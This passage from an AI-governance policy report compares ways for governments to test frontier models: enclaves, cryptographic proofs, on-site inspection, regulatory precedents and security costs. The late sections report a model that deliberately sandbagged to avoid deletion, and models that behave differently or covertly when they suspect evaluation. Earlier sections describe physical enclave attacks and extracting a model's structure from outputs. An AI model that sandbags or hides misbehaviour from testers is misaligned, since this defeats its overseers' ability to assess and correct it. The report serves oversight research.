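These systems also have problems with accuracy and secrecy. Chips normally run models with slightly inexact arithmetic, and the results can vary from run to run, so Sable first converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. In one test, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's at about 14 per cent of positions. Two other converted models lost less than two percentage points on standard benchmarks. Average test scores would therefore probably change little, but a converted model might not give a rare dangerous answer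 that the original would.

Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs from each commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that would remove this limit. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the weights.

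None of these proofs can keep the overseer's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on them. The proofs are most useful for checking a model's identity. An overseer with secret questions would still need an enclave or its own copy of the model.

### Keeping the government's questions secret

Both the interface and the proofs show the developer what the government is testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. If test questions get into a later model's training data, even by accident, that model may score well because it has seen the answers. A study cited by Trask and colleagues in the 2026 report found strong signs of such leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined.

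The best way to protect ordinary test questions is to write new ones for each model and have a contract that forbids the developer to store the prompts. An overseer can write new hacking exercises fairly easily. It can't so easily replace a question that is secret because it describes a real weapon, and the developer could expose that question by logging it by mistake. Such questions need an enclave that the developer doesn't operate. If the model is too large for an enclave, the test has to run on a classified system, which needs a copy of the weights.

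### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and release a different one. This could also happen innocently, since models often change in the last weeks before release. The overseer can record a fingerprint of the weights it tested, in an enclave or through a cryptographic commitment, and later ask the developer to prove that a random selection of the public service's answers came from those weights.

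Until such proofs are routine, the overseer can compare the two models' behaviour, which Brundage and colleagues call a statistical signature. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a prompt 70 per cent of the time and the public one 50 per cent. About 200 answers from each would show a clear difference, and the overseer could repeat the comparison with many prompts.

Brundage and colleagues warn that even if the tested and released models have matching weights, a developer can change the released model's behaviour through its hidden instructions, filters and tools, or by sending some users to another model. They therefore want continuous monitoring after release. Versions without safeguards are even harder to check, because their weights are supposed to differ from those of the released model. To connect the two, an overseer would need training records that show how the developer made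 one from the other.

### Attackers who can open the machine

Enclaves protect well against a hacker who takes over the surrounding software, but less well against someone with tools and access to the hardware. Nvidia's description of its H100 protections excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and a developer might send its weights there.

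The developer can reduce this danger by accepting attestations only from machines it has registered, so that a key stolen from another machine is useless. It can also reject software versions with known flaws, which *Attestable Audits* proposes as a response to newly discovered attacks. Participants in the AViD workshop discussed enclosures that block tampering or at least record it. These measures make an attack harder, but researchers haven't shown that they would stop a foreign intelligence service with unsupervised physical access to the machine.

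The choice of who hosts the machine should depend on whether it would be worse to lose the weights or the test questions. If the developer hosts it, the weights face little extra risk, and a physical attack mainly threatens the questions. This is the better choice for most tests, because an overseer can write new questions if the old ones are stolen, while a developer has no way to recall stolen weights. If the questions are classified, the government may want to host the machine itself, but it would then need much of the physical security it had hoped to avoid.

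### Secrets that leak through measurements

Charnock and colleagues warn that the measurements an interface returns can reveal part of a model's design, even without a break-in. At the last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the internal list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. A tester who collects somewhat more than 8,000 full lists can count the patterns, which reveals the model's width, and work out much of the final table.

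The developer can prevent most of this leakage by returning less data. A tester who wants the probability of one dangerous answer needs a single number, which the server can calculate without releasing the full lists of probabilities. Rounding the numbers and limiting how many requests a tester can make would slow down anyone trying to reconstruct the rest. When exploratory research needs the raw measurements, the tester can work on the developer's premises and take away only the conclusions.

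### What the two papers of January 2026 recommend

Both papers try to specify how much access an outside tester should get. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice:

- The lowest level combines black-box access, including versions without safeguards, with basic information about training and more detail on the safeguards. They think it suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.
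- The middle level adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. It suits models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- The highest level adds white-box access and full internal reports. It suits very large jumps in capability, or cases where privacy tools make such access safe.

The authors would give testers at least 20 business days at the lower two levels and longer at the highest. They believe frontier developers could provide the middle level now, using interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other existing safeguards. That seems right for the weights, since developers have already offered most of that level's technical features separately. But the levels reflect only publicly known practice, and the authors accept that others may read the Code differently.

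Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence outsiders can place in the conclusions. An audit at the lowest level examines one system over a few weeks or months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. An audit at the next level takes months, covers more of the company and checks its claims directly. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

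The two highest levels would require years of continuous oversight. The top one is meant to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors, and would include surprise inspections, hardware attestation and taking apart sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that neither level was feasible yet, but that both might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

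To get there, they recommend accrediting auditors, creating a body to supervise them and funding trials of the more advanced methods. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, and to protect researchers who test in good faith from legal action. They expect the top level to need government involvement.

Neither paper requires auditors to take a copy of the weights, even at its highest level. But both depend on tools that are not yet ready for white-box tests of the largest models. Until they are, an overseer that wants such tests will have to run them on the developer's premises or take custody of the weights.

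## How other regulators handle dangerous or valuable secrets

Governments already supervise industries whose secrets a foreign state or a competitor would want. None of those secrets is quite like model weights, which a thief can copy in hours and use immediately, and which an overseer may need to run and modify as well as read. But regulators in these industries have spent years deciding which sensitive material to take away and which to leave with the companies they oversee.

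| System | Copy, or inspection in place? | Whom it vets | Penalty for a leak | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (US) | Copies of security plans; the fuel stays at the plant | Almost everyone who reads protected documents | Fines, prison | A list of sites published by mistake; hacked staff accounts |
| Banks (US) | Both | Examiners | Up to ten years in prison | A leak to a former colleague; hacked email |
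| Pesticides and drugs (US, EU) | Copies of nearly all the evidence | Agency staff and contractors | Up to a year in prison (US) | Insider trading; stolen vaccine documents |
| Chemical weapons (international) | In place; samples sometimes leave | Inspectors, whom states can reject in advance | Dismissal; prosecution if the inspector loses immunity | An attempted hack; leaks by former inspectors |
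| Huawei's products (UK) | In place, in Huawei's own building | All staff, to the level of intelligence officers | Prosecution under the Official Secrets Act | Incomplete code; reports that reached Huawei too early |

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants in the United States. Some licensees need classified data, for example on enriching uranium, and may keep it on their premises. The NRC's *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* requires a company to submit a floor plan, its security procedures and details of any foreign ownership or influence. The NRC reviews the site. Key managers and a security officer need personal clearances. Licensees cannot receive Top Secret material.

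Much of the information that would help someone attack a reactor, such as alarm layouts and guards' patrol routes, isn't classified. *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* recounts that Congress created a protected category for it, called Safeguards Information, in 1980. The detailed rule, which FindLaw reproduces, generally limits access to people who need the information for their work and have passed an FBI criminal records check and a background check. Staff must keep unattended documents in a locked container and may process them only on a computer with no connection to any network that unauthorised people can use. The rule also covers inspection reports that reveal weaknesses the plant hasn't fixed. Schedules for a series of nuclear shipments lose their protection ten days after the last shipment.

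Deliberately breaking the rule can bring up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the aim was to help a foreign country. The known failures have been more mundane than insider espionage. In 2009 the Government Printing Office put a 266-page list of American civilian nuclear sites on its website, even though the pages were marked "highly confidential". Officials had prepared the list for international inspectors and sent it to Congress. The NRC's inspector general later found that foreign hackers had twice got into NRC computers by sending staff deceptive emails.

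An AI law could copy the Safeguards Information category almost unchanged for descriptions of a developer's security and for red-teaming transcripts. These are documents, so people can read them on a laptop that is stored in a locked safe. eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* applies the duty of protection to anyone who produces or receives the information, so a developer, an overseer and a contractor would all have to meet it. The nuclear rule also presumes that law enforcement agencies' own procedures are good enough, which an AI law should probably leave out after this year's thefts from the FBI.

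The nuclear law on classified data is also broader than ordinary classification. It covers all data on designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel, and the government has long interpreted it to include data that private people produce on their own. A similar law for AI could let the government classify weights on a company's own servers, which it would struggle to do today. But such a law might not keep know-how secret for long. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar information. Algorithmic insights could become public in the same way, since laboratories often discover the same method independently.

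The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves a reactor's fuel with the plant's operator. It stations inspectors at the plant, and at least every three years it has a mock attack force test the guards there. Theft of model weights would be harder to notice than theft of fuel. Fuel is heavy and radioactive, and a missing quantity should show up in the plant's inventory records. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by checking that the file is still there.

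### Banks

Bank examiners can see almost everything a bank has, including its loans, its customers' accounts and the weaknesses in its computer security. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year. They also take copies and write reports, which is why the hackers who got into the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) found so much.

The Federal Reserve's rules, published as eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), define confidential supervisory information as whatever the Federal Reserve Board creates or obtains in supervising a bank, and anything derived from it. This information remains the Board's property even when it is in the bank's files. A bank can show its examination report to its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who agree in writing to protect it, but not to a journalist or an investor. The bank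 can still use its own business records as it likes, although the Board's copies are confidential.

The Board can share the material freely with other bank supervisors for supervisory purposes. Most other agencies have to ask in writing, explain why they can't get the information elsewhere, name the legal purpose and promise not to pass it on.

Leaking can bring up to ten years in prison under the law against stealing government property, according to a table of penalties for disclosing information from the OCC, but sentences have been milder. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation, and Goldman paid two regulators about $86 million. The Federal Reserve Board also fined a state-owned foreign bank $2.4 million for disclosing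 supervisory information (WBK Industry News, *Federal Reserve Board Fines International Bank $2.4 Million for Disclosing CSI*). *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes an order against a former bank employee who had apparently given an examination report to the press.

AI overseers could use two parts of this system. The first is the Freedom of Information Act's separate exemption for bank examinations, which covers the examiners' own findings. CAISI has no equivalent, and Exemption 4 may not protect the scores from its own tests. The second is the set of restrictions on other agencies, which would address developers' fear that the government will use their material for something unrelated, such as a contract dispute.

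However, a law this broad hides information the public might want. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only afterwards. If the same law applied to AI, it would stop developers from publishing only the flattering parts of a government test, but it would also keep the public from learning that a model had failed.

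Bank secrets also lose value faster than weights do, because a bank's financial position changes every quarter. An examiner only has to read a bank's records. A stolen loan file can't be used to find flaws in other people's software, as stolen weights could be.

### Pesticides and drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug or pesticide must give the regulator evidence that the product meets the legal standard for safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives results for individual patients, which its statisticians can reanalyse, and a detailed description of how the company makes the drug. The Environmental Protection Agency receives a pesticide's full formula and studies of its effects on people and wildlife.

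Sometimes a supplier wants to keep a secret from its own customer. The supplier can send the details straight to the FDA in a "drug master file", and the customer's application refers to that file without revealing its contents. A company that sells training data could use the same method to tell an AI overseer what it won't tell the developer.

Companies accept all this because they can't sell their products without approval. The Supreme Court considered this exchange in *Monsanto*. The law also limits how competitors can use the data. For ten years after a new pesticide is registered, a competitor generally needs the original company's permission to rely on its data in an application. The agency also must not knowingly give the data to businesses that sell pesticides abroad, since a competitor might use it to win approval from another government.

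In one of the worst known abuses of these secrets by an official, Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used the agency's internal records to learn of drug approvals before they were public and made more than $3 million by insider trading in drug companies' shares. He went to prison for five years.

In late 2020, hackers stole files about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, Europe's drug regulator, and later put some of them online. The agency found that the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before posting it, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

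The theft did not let anyone produce the vaccine immediately, because a thief would still have needed a factory, skilled staff and, in most countries, a regulator's approval to sell it. Drug regulators can accept the risk of holding so many secrets partly because they control the markets where those secrets are worth most. A foreign intelligence service, however, needs no approval to run stolen model weights in its own building.

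Most AI oversight in the United States also lacks the pressure to submit, because it is voluntary. The Senate bill S.2938 would create that pressure, but it would not provide the protection from rivals that makes the exchange tolerable for pesticide companies.

### Chemical weapons inspections

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have industrial uses, so enforcing the ban means inspecting civilian factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly visits sites to check what states have declared. It can also carry out "challenge inspections" when one state suspects another of breaking the ban, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The inspectors come from many countries, and a company might reasonably worry that they will remember confidential information they see.

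Under the treaty's rules on managed access, a state undergoing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking for substances on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

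Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory is making a nerve agent. They take a sample from a pipe, and their instrument compares it with a library of listed chemicals and displays only the matches. If there are none, the inspectors leave without learning what the factory does make.

Samples can also go to independent laboratories, which must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. The United States does not allow samples taken on its territory to leave the country. This keeps American companies' secrets in the United States, but other states have to place more trust in tests done there.

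The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex is as binding as its main text, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. If an inspector leaks a company's secrets, the OPCW can discipline the inspector and lift their immunity so that a state can prosecute, but it accepts no liability for the company's loss. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria.

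Managed access would suit an AI inspector checking a specific statement. If a developer declares that it removed certain virology papers from its training data, inspectors could run an agreed search on the developer's machines and take away only the number of matches.

Managed access suits open-ended testing much less. The OPCW has a list of chemicals to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do. Testers have to try something, study the answer and then try something else, and restricting their access to the model's internals may hide what they need to see. Managed access is also less proven than its reputation suggests. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the strictest form of managed access has been used only in exercises.

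### The centre that examined Huawei's products

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, began supplying equipment for Britain's networks in the 2000s. To reassure the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the building met the government's standard for secure facilities, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). Staff had to be British and needed the same level of vetting as members of the intelligence services, and some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire.

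In 2013 a parliamentary committee warned that Huawei's staffing of its own cyber security evaluation centre meant "Huawei effectively policing themselves", as quoted in ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to take over. The government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), decided that the staff should remain Huawei employees because this gave them full access to the company's code and engineers, while Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. GCHQ instead got the leading role in senior appointments, and a new board chaired by a GCHQ official ordered yearly audits of the centre's independence.

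Government inspectors at an AI developer could encounter similar agreements between the developer and its data sellers and cloud companies. Putting vetted people on the developer's payroll would avoid that problem but make their independence harder to believe.

The centre was good at finding flaws, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Officials did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. But more inspection lowered the board's confidence. In 2015 the board judged that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, but by 2018 it could give only "limited assurance", according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

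One reason was that the centre could not show that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Engineers write software as source code, and a build process turns it into the program that runs. The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei seems to have provided all of it only from 2017. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's disorderly build process for the continuing problem, and added that even a perfect match would not show that the code was well made or secure. By the end of that year the centre had matched eight product builds, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

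Matching two copies of an AI model's weights is easier than matching Huawei's code, because weights don't go through a build process and an overseer only needs to compare the files' fingerprints. As with Huawei's code, though, a match doesn't show that the model is safe.

Keeping pace with AI developers would be harder. The centre had about 40 staff and aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years. An AI developer would replace its model several times in that period.

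The centre normally sent its findings to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed telling Huawei about a flaw of national importance so that Britain could protect itself first. The auditors also found that three reports on minor issues had reached Huawei early. An AI overseer that finds a dangerous capability would need a similar rule on who is told first, especially if the developer might retrain the model before anyone could repeat the test.

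Huawei's ownership also affected which products the centre could examine. In 2020, a contractual matter limited the government's choice of products in practice, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* noted that the government then published no report for nearly two years.

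The centre is weaker evidence about preventing theft. Britain was worried about what Huawei's equipment might do, not about spies stealing Huawei's code, so the centre's record doesn't show how well a similar building would protect something the best-equipped intelligence services wanted.

### When regulators take a copy

Regulators in these five systems mostly hold information about a dangerous or valuable thing and leave the thing itself with its owner. They keep copies when their staff need months with the material and a thief could do little with it alone. Drug regulators also benefit from controlling the market where a thief would want to sell. Regulators inspect on site when a loss would be dangerous in itself, as with nuclear fuel, or when the owner wouldn't trust them with a copy, as with a chemical company's processes.

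If AI regulation followed this pattern, developers would keep the weights, while safety reports, incident reports and test results could go to the overseer. Those records would still need strong protection, because every leak described above involved documents or data rather than fuel, drugs or chemicals.

Inspection in place lets the owner influence what inspectors see. Huawei's headquarters, for example, sent incomplete code for years. The OPCW can guard against this by sending a sample to an independent laboratory, but an AI overseer would need the whole weights file, because a small piece doesn't show what the model can do. A temporary copy is therefore easiest to justify when the overseer has reason to think tests on the developer's machines would give false results, or when its questions are too secret to send there.

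Five systems are a small sample, and none involves anything as easy to copy and as immediately useful as weights. That difference strengthens the case for leaving weights in place, since regulators leave nuclear fuel at the plant even though it is much harder to steal than weights.

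## How security requirements raise the price of oversight

Leaving the weights with the developer is safer and cheaper than giving the overseer a copy. Protecting a copy costs the overseer money, but the main drawbacks are lost testing time, experts it can't use and results it can't publish. Whether a copy is worth these drawbacks depends on what the overseer would miss with shallower access, and on how much of that it could learn in other ways.

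### Buildings and hardware

The room itself is fairly cheap. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives a figure of around $500 for large SCIFs and notes that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. At $1,000 per square foot, a 1,000-square-foot room for a few testers and their servers would cost about $1 million, excluding chips. An official then has to accredit the room, which involves design reviews, inspections and tests. Adamo Security, a company that works on such projects, says even the smallest ones rarely get from bidding to moving in within six months.

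These prices are for an ordinary SCIF, which would not meet the draft SL5 standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that figure is for large government-owned AI data centres. Nevo would build these only after small pilot sites, which could run finished models but not train new ones. An overseer with a few servers needs something closer to a pilot site, for which Nevo gives no price. It would certainly cost far less, though not in proportion to its size, because even a two-rack facility needs guards, vetted staff and shielding.

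### Vetting delays

A Top Secret clearance takes two months or eight, depending on how much of the process one counts. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports how long background investigations take, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) leaves out the slowest tenth. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* cites the council's figures for the whole process across government. The trade site ClearanceJobs reports how long the whole process takes for defence contractors' staff, which is the closest match for an outside AI expert whom an overseer hires through a contractor.

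| Source | What it measures | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Accountability Council | Investigation only, fastest 90 per cent, spring 2026 | 40 days | 60 days |
| Jones | Whole process, all of government, late 2025 | 92 or 104 days | 205 days |
| ClearanceJobs | Whole process, contractors' staff, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The second row has two figures for Secret clearances because the council changed its number for the same quarter without explaining why. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found inaccurate and incomplete clearance statistics for mid-2024, including a calculation error by the agency that conducts most investigations. The exact numbers therefore don't deserve much weight, but every figure for the whole process amounts to months.

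The council's figure for investigations for the most sensitive jobs, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 days to 60. But the number of unfinished investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the summer. For contractors, the longest part of the wait is now the decision whether to grant the clearance, which took officials 126 of the 243 days. The investigating agency says AI is cutting some checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If AI can also speed up the decisions, these delays may shrink considerably.

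An overseer can also reduce the wait by recruiting people who already hold clearances. According to the council, about 80 per cent of new workers start after preliminary checks such as fingerprints, before their vetting is complete. Those checks may be enough for someone who writes hacking exercises on an unclassified computer, but they would be a weak basis for letting someone near the weights of an unreleased model without safeguards.

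For a permanent team, vetting is mostly a delay at the start. It is a bigger problem when a model behaves strangely in the first week of a 30-day review and the one researcher who understands the behaviour has no clearance, because the background investigation alone would take twice as long as the review.

### Fewer experts and slower work

US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who know most about how AI models work internally. Other researchers are eligible but won't accept the conditions. For example, an academic who needs publications may not want to spend a year on results that stay secret.

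Agencies can struggle to fill even ordinary security jobs. In September 2026, CISA, which helps carry out Executive Order 14409, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Few are likely to be AI testers, but an office hiring AI testers has to compete for the time of the same background investigators.

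People who are granted access work more slowly on an isolated network because they can't download a missing software library or send a puzzling result to a colleague elsewhere. Agencies don't seem to have published measurements of the slowdown, so any estimate of its effect on a review has to rely on assumptions.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for two months and committed several teams to improving its security. The aim was to contain the models rather than to stop thieves, but the pause took away testing time just as anti-theft work can. If a 30-day review had fallen within the pause, the overseer would have had no results for the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

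### Results that outsiders can't check

Classifying a test protects its questions, but it also prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Developers can't easily catch errors either. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that officials will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding.

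Mistakes can be harder to catch in classified tests. UK AISI set up some tasks wrongly in the July exercise that led to its pause, and outsiders know because the institute disclosed the error. A similar error in a classified test could make a model look less capable than it is. Officials might then reuse the faulty test on every later model, since nobody outside would try to reproduce the score.

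An overseer can recover some of this lost scrutiny by publishing its scoring method with a set of substitute questions on the same skills. Other researchers could then check the method for faults without seeing the secret questions. The White House has been much more secretive, withholding the framework itself.

### How much of a 30-day review is left for testing

The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model. Earlier drafts reportedly gave it 90, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Thirty days is about 21 working days, and the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations, so a delay of more than about one working day would leave reviewers less than that minimum.

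The table subtracts assumed amounts of time that security might take. The assumptions are that testers need four new tools, such as a program that looks for signs of deception in the model's activations, and that testing stops while they wait for approval.

| Working days | Remote access | Custody | Custody, three tools approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the review | 21 | 21 | 21 |
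| Transferring the weights | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Setting up and checking the system | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Approving tools | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| **Left for testing** | **18** | **8** | **14** |

Most of the two days for transfer are spent encrypting the weights, carrying them to the site, scanning them and confirming that the file arrived intact. Approving each tool takes half a day with remote access, where the developer checks that the tool won't leak the weights, and two days in a weight enclave, where staff must test and sign all code.

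Under these assumptions, remote access leaves 20 − *n*/2 days for testing, where *n* is the number of new tools, and custody leaves 16 − 2*n*. With eight new tools, remote access leaves 16 days and custody leaves none. Custody therefore reduces testing time least when the overseer repeats the same tests on every model, because the overseer can get those tools approved in advance. It reduces testing time most when somebody thinks of a new tool halfway through.

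The table probably overstates the effect of approval delays on standard tests, since testers could run these while they waited for approval. It understates the effect on exploratory research, because a new tool rarely works the first time. If a tool needs 20 revisions and each takes 15 minutes on an ordinary computer, the researcher finishes in five hours. If each revision needs an approval that takes half a day, the work takes ten working days. At two days per approval it takes 40, about twice the length of the review.

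A longer review would help custody more than it would help remote access. Ninety calendar days contain about 64 working days, so the same 13 days of security work would leave 51 for testing, or 80 per cent of the working days instead of 38 per cent. But a thief would also have three times as long to steal the copy.

Eight days is very little time for deep work. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually identify only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new methods, build specialised tools or rerun failed tests. An overseer that takes custody for 30 days could therefore get the deepest access available but have time only for tests it could have run through an ordinary account.

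### What cheap access misses

Outputs alone are often enough to show that a model is dangerous, for example when it breaks into a practice network. A failure to break in is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, refuse to use it or hide it.

Most later arguments for deeper access originate in the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. Their reasoning rests largely on the fact that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of five tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10<sup>25</sup> such sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Gradients let testers direct the search towards inputs that bring the model closer to misbehaving, though they may still miss the sequence that triggers it.

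Since 2024 the argument has increasingly concerned loss of control, meaning that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Outputs answer several questions about this risk poorly:

- Does the model have a hidden goal? If it acts on the goal only when the stakes are real, its answers in a test will look normal.
- Is it underperforming on purpose? A low score looks the same whether the model can't solve the problem or won't.
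- Does it behave better when it suspects a test? Testers see only how it behaves in tests.
- Has safety training removed a harmful tendency, or taught the model not to show it?
- Does the reasoning it writes down match what it is computing internally?

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid deletion. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Access to its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, and so could fine-tuning the model on correct answers and repeating the test.

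The best evidence on how models behave under test comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning sometimes includes speculation that it is in a test. The researchers edited the reasoning and measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information. Removing the remarks about testing raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing. Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper access, but the measured change in behaviour doesn't depend on its opinion of why access matters.

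Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough, because the model may suspect a test without writing that down. According to IAPS, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for the previous model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Apollo Research cites 6.5 per cent for the same model, from a different analysis. White-box measurements evidently depend a lot on the method, so an overseer should want to repeat them itself instead of relying on the developer's number.

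The newest models suspect more often that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

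A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. But the high rate makes any change much harder to measure from outputs. If testers run a scenario 200 times, only about eight runs will be free of suspicion, which is too few for a reliable comparison, and those eight may also be unusual in other ways. To learn what the model does when it isn't suspicious, testers have to reduce the suspicion by editing the model's reasoning or suppressing the internal activity associated with it.

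Even developers don't always report whether a model's awareness of being tested makes its behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's own white-box review found signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Outside testers with the right access could try to measure it.

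Even with white-box access, overseers may not get an answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. In a separate personal comment, Taylor says that testers can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in a model, at least when the model is aware of those goals. Testers can do this with white-box methods, or more simply by writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Taylor warns that today's models may be an easy case.

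Overseers can recover much of what cheap access misses without taking custody of the model weights. Apollo Research asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards, access to activations, and "steerable endpoints", which are connections to a model in which the developer has suppressed internal signs that the model is treating an input as a test. A developer could provide all of these from its own servers. Apollo accepts that protecting such access requires infrastructure that still has to be built.

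### Four policies and their costs

Governments could respond to these costs in several ways. The starting times in the table are rough guesses.

| Policy | When it could start | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build secure government capacity first | Years for full-scale sites, sooner for pilots | Money, and years without deep tests | Know-how that people remember |
| Leave weights with developers and improve remote access | Months | Developers' staff time | Questions too secret to send, and dishonest developers |
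| Use federally funded research centres | Months, if they have suitable hardware | Another organisation in the process | Public checking of secret results |
| Accept shallower tests | Now | Little | Hidden goals and deliberate underperformance |

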